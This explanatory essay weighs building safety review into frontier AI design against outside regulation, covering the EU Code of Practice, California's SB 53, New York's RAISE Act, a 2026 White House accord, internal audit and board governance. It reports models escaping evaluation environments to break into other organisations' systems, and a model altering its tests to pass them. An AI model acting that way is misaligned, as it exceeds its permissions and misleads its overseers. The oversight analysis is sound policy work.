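# Should frontier AI developers be required to build safety review into design, with outside regulators checking them?

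## What would be required, and what is required already

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Before a company releases a model, its staff test the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, and its executives decide whether the results are good enough to go ahead. Since 2025, lawmakers in Europe, California and New York have placed legal duties on companies making that decision. People disagree about how much further lawmakers should go.

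One proposal would place two legal requirements on developers. The first is to treat safety as part of designing a model, as an aircraft maker treats strength as part of designing a wing, and to submit the design to reviewers who are independent of the project. The second is to answer to an outside regulator, a public body with legal power to demand information, set requirements and impose penalties. Some people want both requirements and some want only one. Others would license private reviewers in place of a regulator, and others would require nothing.

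Most of the vocabulary and most of the evidence on whether such rules work come from older industries where design errors kill people.

### Safety culture and independent review

On 26 April 1986 a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant exploded during a test, after operators had switched off several of its protective systems. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, used the phrase "safety culture" in its report on the accident later that year. The phrase came into wide use without an agreed meaning, and in 1991 the group published a report to define it. The group defined safety culture as whatever in an organisation's character and its people's attitudes makes safety problems get the attention they deserve, ahead of everything else. Under the 1991 report, governments and boards had to set policy and supply resources,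 managers had to make clear who was responsible for what, and individual workers had to keep asking questions.

A year later, the group revised its view of the accident. Based on new information, it shifted much of the blame from the operators to the reactor's design. It also found a deficient safety culture throughout the Soviet organisations that designed, ran and regulated nuclear plants. On that reading, a regulator can have a bad safety culture, and so can a design office whose staff never operate a reactor. This weakens the case for relying on a company's culture instead of a regulator, or on a regulator to fix a bad culture.

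A shorter definition is enough for AI developers. Safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats safety when it conflicts with schedule or profit. The conflict matters because almost any company will favour safety when doing so requires no sacrifice.

Independent engineering review is easier to define. It is technical review of a design by qualified engineers who do not answer to the project they review. Reviewers need the expertise to assess the design, which an accountant from another firm would lack, and independence from the project, which its deputy head would lack because they want it to ship. Some organisations also create a technical authority, a person or office inside the organisation whose approval a project needs and whose budget and career do not depend on that project. Unlike a reviewer, who can only advise changes, a technical authority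 can block a project by withholding approval.

### One model from design to release

Suppose both parts of the proposal are law, and a developer sets out to build a model that writes and runs software by itself for days at a time. Four people will have some view of the work. A project engineer builds the model, and an internal reviewer holds technical authority over it. An embedded evaluator comes from an outside body but works in the developer's building, with access close to an employee's. AI companies let in the first such evaluators in 2026. The fourth person is an official at the regulator, who works elsewhere.

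At the design stage, the model exists only as plans. The team decides what data to use, which behaviour the training will reward, which tools the model may operate, whether the test machines have any route to the public internet, and what the logs will record. The engineer sees all of this and wrote some of it, but can stop a bad choice only by persuading the head of the project. The internal reviewer reads the same plans and can refuse to sign them, and the project gets no computing time without that signature. The embedded evaluator can sit in the meeting and ask why the test machines need an internet connection. Nobody has to obey the evaluator, but a written objection stays in the files of an organisation that the project head does not control.

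Under a weak statute, the official sees nothing at this point. A strong one bars the developer from starting training until the official accepts a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Because the model does not exist yet, its safety case has to rely on how earlier models behaved and how well the company could contain unexpected behavior. This makes it weaker than a safety case for an oil platform.

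Training then runs for weeks or months on thousands of chips, and the model develops abilities and habits that no one planned. The engineer may notice that the model has learned to pass its programming tests by altering them, and can repair the tests or briefly pause the run. The reviewer's best tool at this stage is a hold point, a level of ability or amount of computing past which the run cannot continue without a new signature. The evaluator can question half-trained versions of the model, including some that have not yet learned to refuse anything, and can compare the team's written reports with what its members say informally. The official has a notice that the run is under way and perhaps an incident report. The power to halt the run is of little use to an official without a specific reason to use it at the time, and that reason has to come from people on site.

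After training, a company often uses its model internally before releasing it. The model writes the company's code, runs experiments and helps to build its successor. A law that begins at release does not cover this stage, even though a model can cause harm before it has any customers. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from environments meant for evaluation and then got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents. In the imagined company, the engineer would find such an event in the logs, provided it had been recorded. The reviewer could cut back the model's permissions, and the evaluator could check whether staff follow the written permissions. The official would hear about the event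 when the developer reported it, within whatever deadline the law sets.

By release, all four have something to examine. The reviewer signs or declines to sign. The evaluator publishes a report, though the developer has a contractual right to redact confidential material. The official can read the finished safety case, test the model, and forbid the launch or order a recall afterwards. A recall works for a model that runs on the developer's own computers. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), anyone may have a copy, and the recall affects only the original. By release, the company has also spent the money and announced the date, whereas the same objection at the design stage would have required it to redraft a plan.

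A developer's engineers know nearly everything about its AI systems but have almost no authority to order changes, while government officials have that authority but know very little about the systems. Every arrangement in the debate tries to combine the knowledge with the authority, and the arrangements differ mostly in the details of contracts and employment.

### Four questions about any reviewer

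One can find those details, and classify any arrangement regardless of what its promoters call it, by asking who pays the reviewer, whom the reviewer reports to, what the reviewer may see, and who can halt the work.

Funding is a commonly suspected cause of capture, the drift of a reviewer or regulator towards the interests of those it is meant to check. A private evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to please that developer. Public funding does not remove the problem, because officials can still depend on the industry for information, expertise and their next job. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, and the officials in his account drew government salaries.

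A reviewer's reporting line determines who can suppress a finding. If the reviewer reports to the head of research, bad news goes first to the person with the most to lose from it. A reviewer who reports to the board can bypass the head of research, and the ability to publish keeps the company from suppressing the finding. Access is a separate matter. An independent body that can only query the finished model will miss a great deal about how the developer made it, while an employee with full access may see everything but not be free to tell anyone.

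Safety review would also require someone with the power to halt work. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. On that account, OpenAI already had people who saw a danger and raised it, but no one whose warnings the executives had to act on, and more testing would not have changed that.

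The four questions are most useful for hybrid arrangements such as delegation, in which a regulator formally transfers some of its checking work to the regulated company's own staff. The US Federal Aviation Administration does this with aircraft makers, so Boeing employees examine parts of a Boeing design and sign findings on the agency's behalf. Boeing pays and manages these employees, but they also answer to the agency for this part of their job. They can see much of what their colleagues see, and the agency keeps the power to refuse a certificate. People can argue at length about whether this is public oversight or self-regulation, but writing down the answers to the four questions leaves less to argue about.

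### The document that the laws build on

The rules now in force start from safety frameworks, which the companies had already been writing for themselves. A framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The first one appeared in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Sixteen companies promised frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, four more joined later, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published one.

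All twelve frameworks include some safeguards on release and some form of accountability, but they differ on when the company would halt its work. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Amazon, Naver and xAI have conditions only for release, while NVIDIA and Magic have them only for development. A company that adopted its framework voluntarily can also change it.

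Lawmakers in the European Union and California have attached legal duties to this document. Their approach, called management-based regulation, requires a company to write, follow and revise its own safety plan, which a regulator then checks. It suits a field in which officials do not know enough to write detailed technical standards, but it leaves the developer to draft the rules it must follow.

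### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act is binding law. Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. For details, developers turn to the ten commitments in the safety and security chapter of the July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Code is a voluntary tool that the Commission accepts as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list of signatories. The Act's duties bind every developer it covers, whether or not they sign. Kodama and Chen (2026) note in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for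 staff at AI companies, that developers outside the Code must prove compliance by other adequate means. The Commission says in its guidelines that these developers should expect more requests for information. Adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the Code's stated objectives, as reproduced in the *Code of Practice Explorer* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and runs a reference site on the Act.

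Which developers are covered depends on a computing threshold. The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies. In their statement, which accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they passed on estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to change it. The threshold can also miss frontier models if developers learn to reach the same capability with less computing.

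On paper, the chapter applies well before release, during design and training. Signatories must assess risk throughout a model's life. Under Measure 1.2, they must run light tests at trigger points they choose, which may be dates, stages of development or amounts of training compute, and carry out a full assessment at least before the model goes on the market. Measure 4.2, which is stronger than most summaries of the Code suggest, allows a signatory to proceed with development, release or use only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

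The word "determined" is weak because the signatory makes the determination itself. It defines the risk tiers, justifies them, applies them with a safety margin that it considers appropriate, and reaches the verdict. The regulator is the AI Office, a part of the Commission, and it first sees the case for releasing a particular model at about the time the developer releases it. The developer must settle its framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission that it has a covered model, and no later than two weeks before the model reaches the market. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. But the Model Report, which justifies releasing a particular model, is due only by the time the model reaches the market. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may supply an interim report by then and deliver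 the full version up to 15 business days later.

In one forward-looking exception, each Model Report must outline the techniques the developer means to use over the following six months, how its next models may differ, and what new safeguards it plans. It must also flag changes that affect oversight, such as the model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to follow. Developers must generally update the reports for their most capable models every six months. By reading these reports closely, the AI Office could learn something about the design of a developer's next model.

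Commitment 8 comes closest in current law to the engineering half of the proposal. Its three measures, on responsibilities, resources and culture, follow the nuclear group's 1991 scheme fairly closely. Measure 8.1 separates four jobs. A board committee or similar body oversees risk. The executives who run research and product "own" the risk that their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and must not also be in charge of research or product. Someone else, usually with an internal audit function, assures the board that the system works. A company organized this way is presumed to have met the measure, and small companies get a lighter version.

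The separation is real, but it falls short of a technical authority. The measure does not require the monitoring executive to sign off on anything, and the decision to proceed can stay with colleagues who run the business. Measure 8.2 does at least require the board to see that the people with these jobs get enough staff, money, information and computing power to do them.

Measure 8.3 requires signatories to promote "a healthy risk culture" and gives examples of what that looks like. In these examples, leaders explain the framework to staff, and staff can challenge decisions about risk. People who assess risk have enough independence, and the right incentives, to do it without bias. Anonymous surveys find that employees feel able to raise concerns, and nobody is punished for taking well-founded evidence to the authorities. An official would struggle to prove that a company's culture is unhealthy,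 but could ask for the survey results, or for the number of internal reports and what happened to each. However, because these indicators are only examples, a developer with poor survey results could point to a different one.

Appendix 3.5 of the Code, as quoted by Kodama and Chen, requires suitably qualified independent evaluators to test each new model in addition to the developer's own team. A developer is exempt if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not appoint one. Evaluators should have adequate time (the Code recommends at least 20 business days), documents, computing and, where security permits, access to the model's internal workings and to a version with minimal guardrails. Any report they produce goes into the Model Report, and a developer that used no evaluator must explain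 why.

After release, a second group reviews the model. Measure 3.5 requires developers to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not retaliate against them for what they publish if they follow certain rules, and may not delay publication by more than 30 business days except in exceptional cases. These protections are useful, but both groups review a model that already exists. Neither group can stop the developer or has any part in deciding how it will build the model.

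According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's AI Office can enforce developers' duties from 2 August 2026, a year after those duties began. Its powers include requesting information, gaining access to models and ordering recalls. Article 101 of the EU AI Act adds fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Signatories of the code must also report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within fifteen. The code's drafting chairs doubted that the office had enough staff to use these powers. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and complained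 that nobody there was responsible for monitoring the frontier of AI development.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and it places heavier duties on those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These larger companies must publish a framework and follow it. According to Kodama and Chen, they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish, failing to report an incident, or breaking their own framework. The maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest of these companies.

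Penalizing developers for breaking their own commitments gives them a reason to keep those commitments vague. The state's attorney general can enforce a commitment to halt training at a stated level of ability, but has little to enforce if the developer commits only to "consider appropriate measures." SB 53 limits this vagueness by listing topics that every framework must cover, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of model weights, internal governance and the use of third parties to assess risk. The last of these is the closest the act comes to requiring an independent reviewer. A developer must describe its approach to outside assessment, but the act sets no minimum standard for that approach.

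SB 53 covers earlier stages of a model's life than its title suggests. The framework must cover the decision to use a model extensively inside the company, as well as the decision to release it. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within one day if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. The act protects employees responsible for assessing or managing risk from reprisal if they take evidence of catastrophic danger to the attorney general or federal authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous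 internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These rules cover the imagined model's internal use and some of its training, but not its design, and the act gives no official the power to stop a training run or a release.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's SB 53. Its duties do not begin until 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen found that developers will have less time to report an incident than in California (72 hours instead of 15 days) and will have to write more detailed frameworks. When she signed the act, Hochul also announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to assess large developers. The office is potentially the more important change, because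 California has not assigned a comparable body to study these companies. Like SB 53, the act relies on frameworks and incident reports and does not require an independent reviewer.

### The White House Accord

The United States has no equivalent federal statute. It has the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA. The accord consists of one page of text and one page of signatures. "Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI, which Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the same day.

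Mascellino describes its four layers. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. An internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems the team finds. An independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. An independent board committee should oversee the other three layers, receive reports from the internal and external auditors, and make sure problems get fixed.

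This is quite a good design. It covers training, so it applies earlier than a release rule would, and it is more explicit than SB 53 about the need for an outside reviewer. Its auditor would examine the company's controls, whereas the EU's evaluators examine the model. A badly run company can produce a model that passes its tests, so the two kinds of review would catch different problems.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The published account of its terms includes no penalty, deadline, standard for auditor independence or duty to publish audit findings. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set standards, and the text leaves open that the measures may one day become law. Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while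 Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility". *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) also reports that Trump is considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, without naming any members.

The accord could become partly enforceable through California law. A signatory that copied the promise of an external audit into its California framework could be fined there for breaking it. Signatories don't have to include the promise, and their lawyers may advise against it.

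None of these four instruments requires a technical authority, meaning an insider whose refusal would stop the project. The table applies the four questions to the reviewers and officials that the three instruments now in operation provide for.

| Reviewer | Who pays | Reports to | May see | Can halt the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk executive, EU Code | The developer | The developer's own leadership | Information and computing appropriate to the risk | Only if the developer grants the power |
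| External evaluator, EU Code | Left open; the developer supplies access and resources | The developer, with any report passed on to the AI Office | The model and documents; internal workings where security permits | No |
| EU AI Office | The public | The European Commission | Unredacted framework and Model Report; the model itself on request | Can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
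| California's officials, SB 53 | The public | The state | Published framework, incident reports, summaries on internal use | No; fines only |
| External auditor, White House Accord | Left open | A committee of the developer's board | Left open | No |

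## The case for making safety the developer's own engineering work

By the time an outside evaluator or an official examines a model, its developer has already chosen the training data, the rewards, the tools and the test network. The case for internal safety engineering is that these early choices determine the system's risks, and only the builders understand them at the time. Tests at the end of development find faults when they are most expensive to repair, and rules written outside the company soon go out of date. If all of this is right, the law should first address how a developer's engineers work.

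### Choices made at the start

Nancy Leveson, an aeronautics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has done much to develop the engineering side of this argument. *An Introduction to System Safety* (Leveson, 2013) discusses the ballistic missiles that the US Air Force developed in the 1950s. Nobody on the Atlas and Titan programmes was specifically assigned to safety. Each engineer was responsible for the reliability of one component, and problems between components went unnoticed. Within 18 months of the Atlas F missiles becoming operational, four of the 71 had exploded in their silos during tests. The air force had usually blamed accidents on pilots, but missiles have no pilots, and investigators traced many of the losses to design, operations and management. The contract for the later Minuteman missile required a formal safety programme.

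Leveson describes safety as an emergent property of a whole system, which arises from how the parts interact. An engineer can learn how reliable a valve is by examining it, but can't call it safe without knowing what it connects to. When NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander, the landing-leg sensors and the engine-shutdown software had both worked as specified. The fault lay in how they interacted, so more reliable parts would not have saved the lander.

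Similarly, a frontier model that can break into computer networks does little harm on a sealed machine, and a test machine with an internet connection poses little danger if the software on it can do very little. Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems when they had both the ability and an open connection. An evaluator who could only question the model could not have found that connection.

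Leveson estimates that engineers make 70 to 90 per cent of the design decisions that affect safety while they are settling the concept, requirements and architecture. If they find a hazard during these stages, they can often remove it by changing the design, but once the product is finished they have to add protective equipment, which usually costs more and works less well.

Leveson gives no source for the figure and was describing spacecraft. It may be too high for AI, because developers discover some of a model's abilities only after training, and they can train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests without starting again. Other early decisions are harder to reverse. If a developer rewards a model for passing tests that it can cheat on, the model may have learned to cheat before anyone checks. A developer that didn't keep logs can't later reconstruct what the model did.

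Leveson's textbook chapter *Integrating Safety into System Engineering* explains that designing for safety means analysing hazards throughout the design process and using each analysis to set constraints that engineers apply to decisions as they make them. It isn't enough for a safety engineer to keep a list of hazards, because designers are unlikely to search volumes of analysis for the page about their own component. The constraints, and the reasons for them, have to be in the documents designers already use.

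The team also has to record its assumptions, since accidents often follow a later change that makes a safe design unsafe. Suppose a developer approves a coding model on the assumption that a person reads every code change before it runs. Six months later, another team removes that step to save time. The unchanged model would pass the same tests, but the reason for thinking it safe no longer holds. If the assumption was written down, someone inside the company could notice the problem the same day.

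### Rules that require a plan

Engineering codes of practice record lessons from past mistakes, but Leveson points out that technology may change too fast for those lessons to accumulate. Governments that want to regulate such technology have a similar problem, and *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sets out when they should respond by requiring companies to do the planning.

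Regulators can write rules for different stages of a company's work. A technology rule requires a factory to fit a particular filter. A performance rule limits what may come out of the chimney. A management rule requires the factory to find out where its pollution comes from and write a plan to reduce it. Requiring a filter makes sense when factories are alike and their technology is stable, and limits make sense when the regulator can measure the smoke cheaply. The case for a management rule is strongest where companies or their technology vary a lot and the results are hard to measure.

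Frontier AI fits that description, though not in every respect. Only a dozen or so companies develop frontier models, and their products are rather similar. However, Coglianese and Lazer count an industry as uniform only if its technology also stays stable over time, and AI technology is far from stable. The outcome that matters is also hard to measure. A regulator can measure a model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge, but what it wants to prevent is a catastrophe that has not happened.

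Their example from food safety shows how such a rule works. American meat inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which is a poor way to detect bacteria. Under rules that the Department of Agriculture issued in 1996, each plant has to list what could go wrong at every stage of processing and identify the points where it can control the danger. For each point the plant sets a limit, monitors it, and states in advance what it will do if a reading exceeds the limit. The department doesn't approve the plan beforehand, but its inspectors can read the records and take their own samples.

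Coglianese, a law professor, and Crum, a computer scientist, apply the theory to AI in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025). They object to the popular word "guardrails" because a guardrail only works beside a road whose course is already known. A ban on using race as a variable, for instance, would not stop a model from discriminating by postcode, and it might stop the developer from checking whether the model does. Coglianese and Crum also point out, in *Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025), that general-purpose models make fixed rules harder still, because one model performs many functions.

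Under Coglianese and Crum's proposal, a company would document what its system is for and how it might fail, monitor the system after release, and revise the plan as it learned more. The law could also require the company to attack the system during training to find weaknesses. Regulators could inspect the documents and the training information behind them. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the testing plan might have asked for more night-time tests before a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. They would accept fixed rules for well-understood dangers, such as requiring a chatbot to give crisis line details to a user who asks about self-harm.

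This case does not depend on trusting companies. Coglianese and Lazer assume that a company can usually work out how to prevent harm more cheaply than a government can, but has little reason to pay for benefits that go to the public or to reveal what it knows. A Massachusetts law they studied required heavy users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, but not to carry them out. Coglianese and Crum cite reductions in air pollution and food poisoning under management rules, but warn that companies may simply "go through the motions" without continuing oversight.

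Whether they do depends a good deal on safety culture, which Leveson treats as part of system safety. In 1968 Jerome Lederer, who ran safety for NASA's crewed Apollo flights, also counted designers' attitudes and top managers' interest as part of it. Building such a culture is harder for AI developers than for airlines or hospitals. A surgeon sees what happens when an operation goes wrong, and a pilot runs through a checklist before every flight. Most of the severe harms that people fear from AI are rare or have not happened yet, and would fall largely on people outside the company. Staff disagree about which of them are real, and there is no daily checklist for dangers that nobody has encountered. The field also takes many of its habits from universities and start-ups, which prize open publication and speed. Regular exercises in which staff attack their own models can supply some of the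 missing routine, but they do less good in a company whose leaders regard them as paperwork.

### Three lines of defence

Large companies have a standard way of dividing up this work, called the three lines of defence. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, adapted it to AI developers in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022).

The first line is the people who build and sell the product. At an AI company, that means research and product teams, up to an executive such as the chief technology officer. They manage the risks of their own work, for example by fine-tuning a model on safer data or limiting who can use it. The second line is the risk function, whose staff give the first line expert help and challenge the first line's decisions. It has a chief risk officer who reports to the chief executive and to the board's risk committee. The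 third line is internal audit, which sits outside management and tells the board whether the first two lines, both part of management, are doing their jobs.

The model became much more popular after the 2007–2008 financial crisis. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors, three-quarters of those who knew the model said their organisation used it. In 2022, Schuett found no sign that the big technology companies or the AI labs used it, but the EU Code now divides jobs in much the same way.

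The popularity of the three lines model is weak evidence that it works. Schuett looked for high-quality studies of whether the model reduces risk and found none. Several criticisms that Schuett reviews apply easily to AI. Companies have often rewarded the first line for putting profit ahead of safety. Risk staff may lack the expertise to challenge engineers, and may not realise that they see only what the engineers choose to show them. When three groups are responsible for catching a mistake, each can assume that another will catch it. The model also gives nobody outside the project a veto, so a company could have all three lines and still have no technical authority.

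### How an internal audit would run

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argued for the third line in particular, meaning a permanent function that examines how well a company manages risk, not just any check that employees happen to carry out. Internal auditors could inform the board and hear from whistleblowers who don't trust their managers.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how internal auditors would do this work. To choose what to audit, they would first read the company's strategy, board papers and safety framework, then draw up a register of risks scored by likelihood and impact. In the paper's sample register, a foreign state stealing a model's weights scores 15, and a safety test that misses a dangerous ability scores 10.

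For each serious risk, the auditors trace how it could turn into harm and mark the points where the company could stop it. If the risk is that someone uses a model for a catastrophic cyberattack, those points include the test of the model's hacking ability, the filter that blocks dangerous answers, the monitoring of use after release, the incident response team and the release decision itself. Each is a possible subject for an audit. The chief audit executive puts the most important ones into a plan for the year and submits it to the board for approval. The sample plan allots 100 days each to auditing the hacking tests and the filter, and 80 to auditing incident response.

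The auditors then ask two things about each safeguard: whether it would work if staff used it as intended, and whether it works in practice. Gomez and colleagues sort the evidence into four types, from the least sensitive to the most:

| Evidence | Examples | What the auditors can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes | Whether a release went ahead over an unresolved safety objection |
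| Procedural | Written procedures, test methods | Whether a safeguard's design could do its job |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records | Whether staff follow the procedures |
| Technical | Model weights, logs, code | Whether the model on sale is the one that passed the safety tests |

An auditor with only the first two types can judge a safeguard's design but not its performance. Gomez and colleagues want auditors who can't get enough technical evidence to state that they offer only "limited assurance". Outsiders are more likely to lack that evidence, since a developer has good reason not to send copies of its weights outside the company, whereas employees can examine the weights on the company's own secure machines.

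The audit report goes to management and the board. In the paper's sample finding, a company had deleted conversation data before anyone could investigate an incident. The auditors recommend keeping the data from suspicious sessions for longer, perhaps 90 days. Management responds with a due date and a named owner, and the auditors later collect evidence that the company has fixed the problem.

The audit function is hard to staff. Auditors recruited from the safety team would need a cooling-off period, because they might otherwise have to assess safeguards they helped design. An outside firm would need access to the company's secrets and, although it looks more independent, may also be trying to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues favour making an employee the chief audit executive, who could bring in outside specialists for particular audits.

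The pace of model releases is a worse problem for outside auditors. Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year, but AI developers release a major model about every 110 days, according to an estimate cited by Gomez and colleagues. A company could replace a model before the auditor's report on it is finished. The paper proposes annual audits for things that change slowly, such as board oversight, automated checks for technical controls, and quick reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens. Auditing everything more often would take safety staff away from their own work.

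All of this comes from a desk study in which Gomez and colleagues reasoned from professional auditing standards and the research literature. They report no interviews with developers and no trial at a company, and they invented the register, plan and finding as illustrations. Their instructions are plausible, but the paper doesn't show how often such auditors would catch a dangerous mistake. Researchers have studied internal audit at length in other industries, and Schuett cites findings that it strengthens a company's internal controls and helps prevent fraud. Schuett also cites a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, which found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, though perceived risk can differ from actual risk.

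### When the chief executive disagrees

Internal auditors can give the board an accurate report and still change nothing. The people who run the company can overrule its internal critics or get rid of them, as happened at OpenAI. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its board kept control after the company adopted a "capped profit" structure in 2019 to attract investment. On 17 November 2023 the board voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Within days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

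In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (2024), Nicholas Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, found a related weakness lower down in OpenAI as it was in October 2024. The board could overrule the company's leaders, but it relied on information from people the chief executive had chosen. A Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous abilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided what to pass on to the leaders and the board. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board, the membership rotated every year, and nothing in the company's safety framework protected members from removal. If the team saw a danger and the group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing.

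Caputo proposes protecting these people the way American law has protected independent agencies such as the Federal Reserve. The Fed's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, and the Fed funds itself from interest on the securities it holds. At an AI company, the board would have to ratify appointments to the safety group, and management could not freely dismiss its members. The group would report directly to the board and draw on a fund that did not depend on the company's growth.

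Caputo concedes that this would slow decisions and cost money. American courts have also been turning against independent agencies, for much the same reasons. Caputo answers that the executive branch still serves the public, whereas an AI company's pursuit of profit can diverge from the public good, so the company needs an internal check more.

These protections would repair the advisory group but do less for the board. OpenAI's directors already had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive in 2023. They used it, but he was soon reinstated and most of them left the board. Caputo accepts that internal institutions may not be enough and that some outside regulation would still be necessary.

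The comparison with the Federal Reserve is also imperfect, because Congress wrote the Fed's protections into law and a president cannot repeal them alone. A safety group's protections would sit in company policies and employment contracts, which a new board could rewrite or buy out. A developer can promise its chief auditor a fixed term and a separate budget, but that promise would hold in a fight like the one in 2023 only if someone outside the company could enforce it.

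## The case for putting outside authority first

Some people argue that lawmakers should establish outside authority first, because a company can rewrite the protections it gives its own critics. They say that until a public body can make a developer open its files and punish it for what they contain, the company's safety staff and internal auditors keep their jobs and access only as long as its leaders allow it.

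Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a proposal that these critics could dispute in his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted every frontier developer to give embedded evaluators continuing, employee-like access. He named METR as a suitable evaluator and compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic would begin without waiting for the other developers.

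Two replies came within days. The newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) answered the question in his title, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, with "No." Dave Karpf (2026), who teaches political communication at George Washington University, attacked the wider idea that the industry can regulate itself in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Together they make four claims that need separate testing: commercial incentives distort judgement inside a company, a company can withdraw access that it gave voluntarily, private reviewers lack democratic standing, and visible self-review delays binding law.

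### Honest executives under commercial pressure

Karpf grants that Amodei has a conscience and believes the essay's warnings, but notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". On Karpf's reading, every proposal in the essay would benefit Anthropic, and the company could revise any that got in its way. Wimbish and Dayen (2026) are less charitable in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggesting that the real reason for a slowdown could be how fast Anthropic and OpenAI are spending investors' money.

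Karpf's version is stronger because it also applies to honest executives. Amodei concedes much of it, writing that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom that makes the risks more acute. OpenAI reportedly dismissed internal warnings, as Karpf would predict, although one case can't show how often this happens.

Commercial incentives can also favour caution. When OpenAI's models hacked into other organisations, the company faced a public backlash, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, opened an investigation into several AI companies. A board has good business reasons to avoid both. But the investigation is itself an exercise of outside authority, so it is weak evidence that companies would be cautious without regulators.

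### Access by invitation

Gyges writes that METR's staff know they can "simply be kicked out of Anthropic" if they don't stay on good terms with the company. Gyges adds that Anthropic could at least have signed a contract giving a real auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish, but chose not to.

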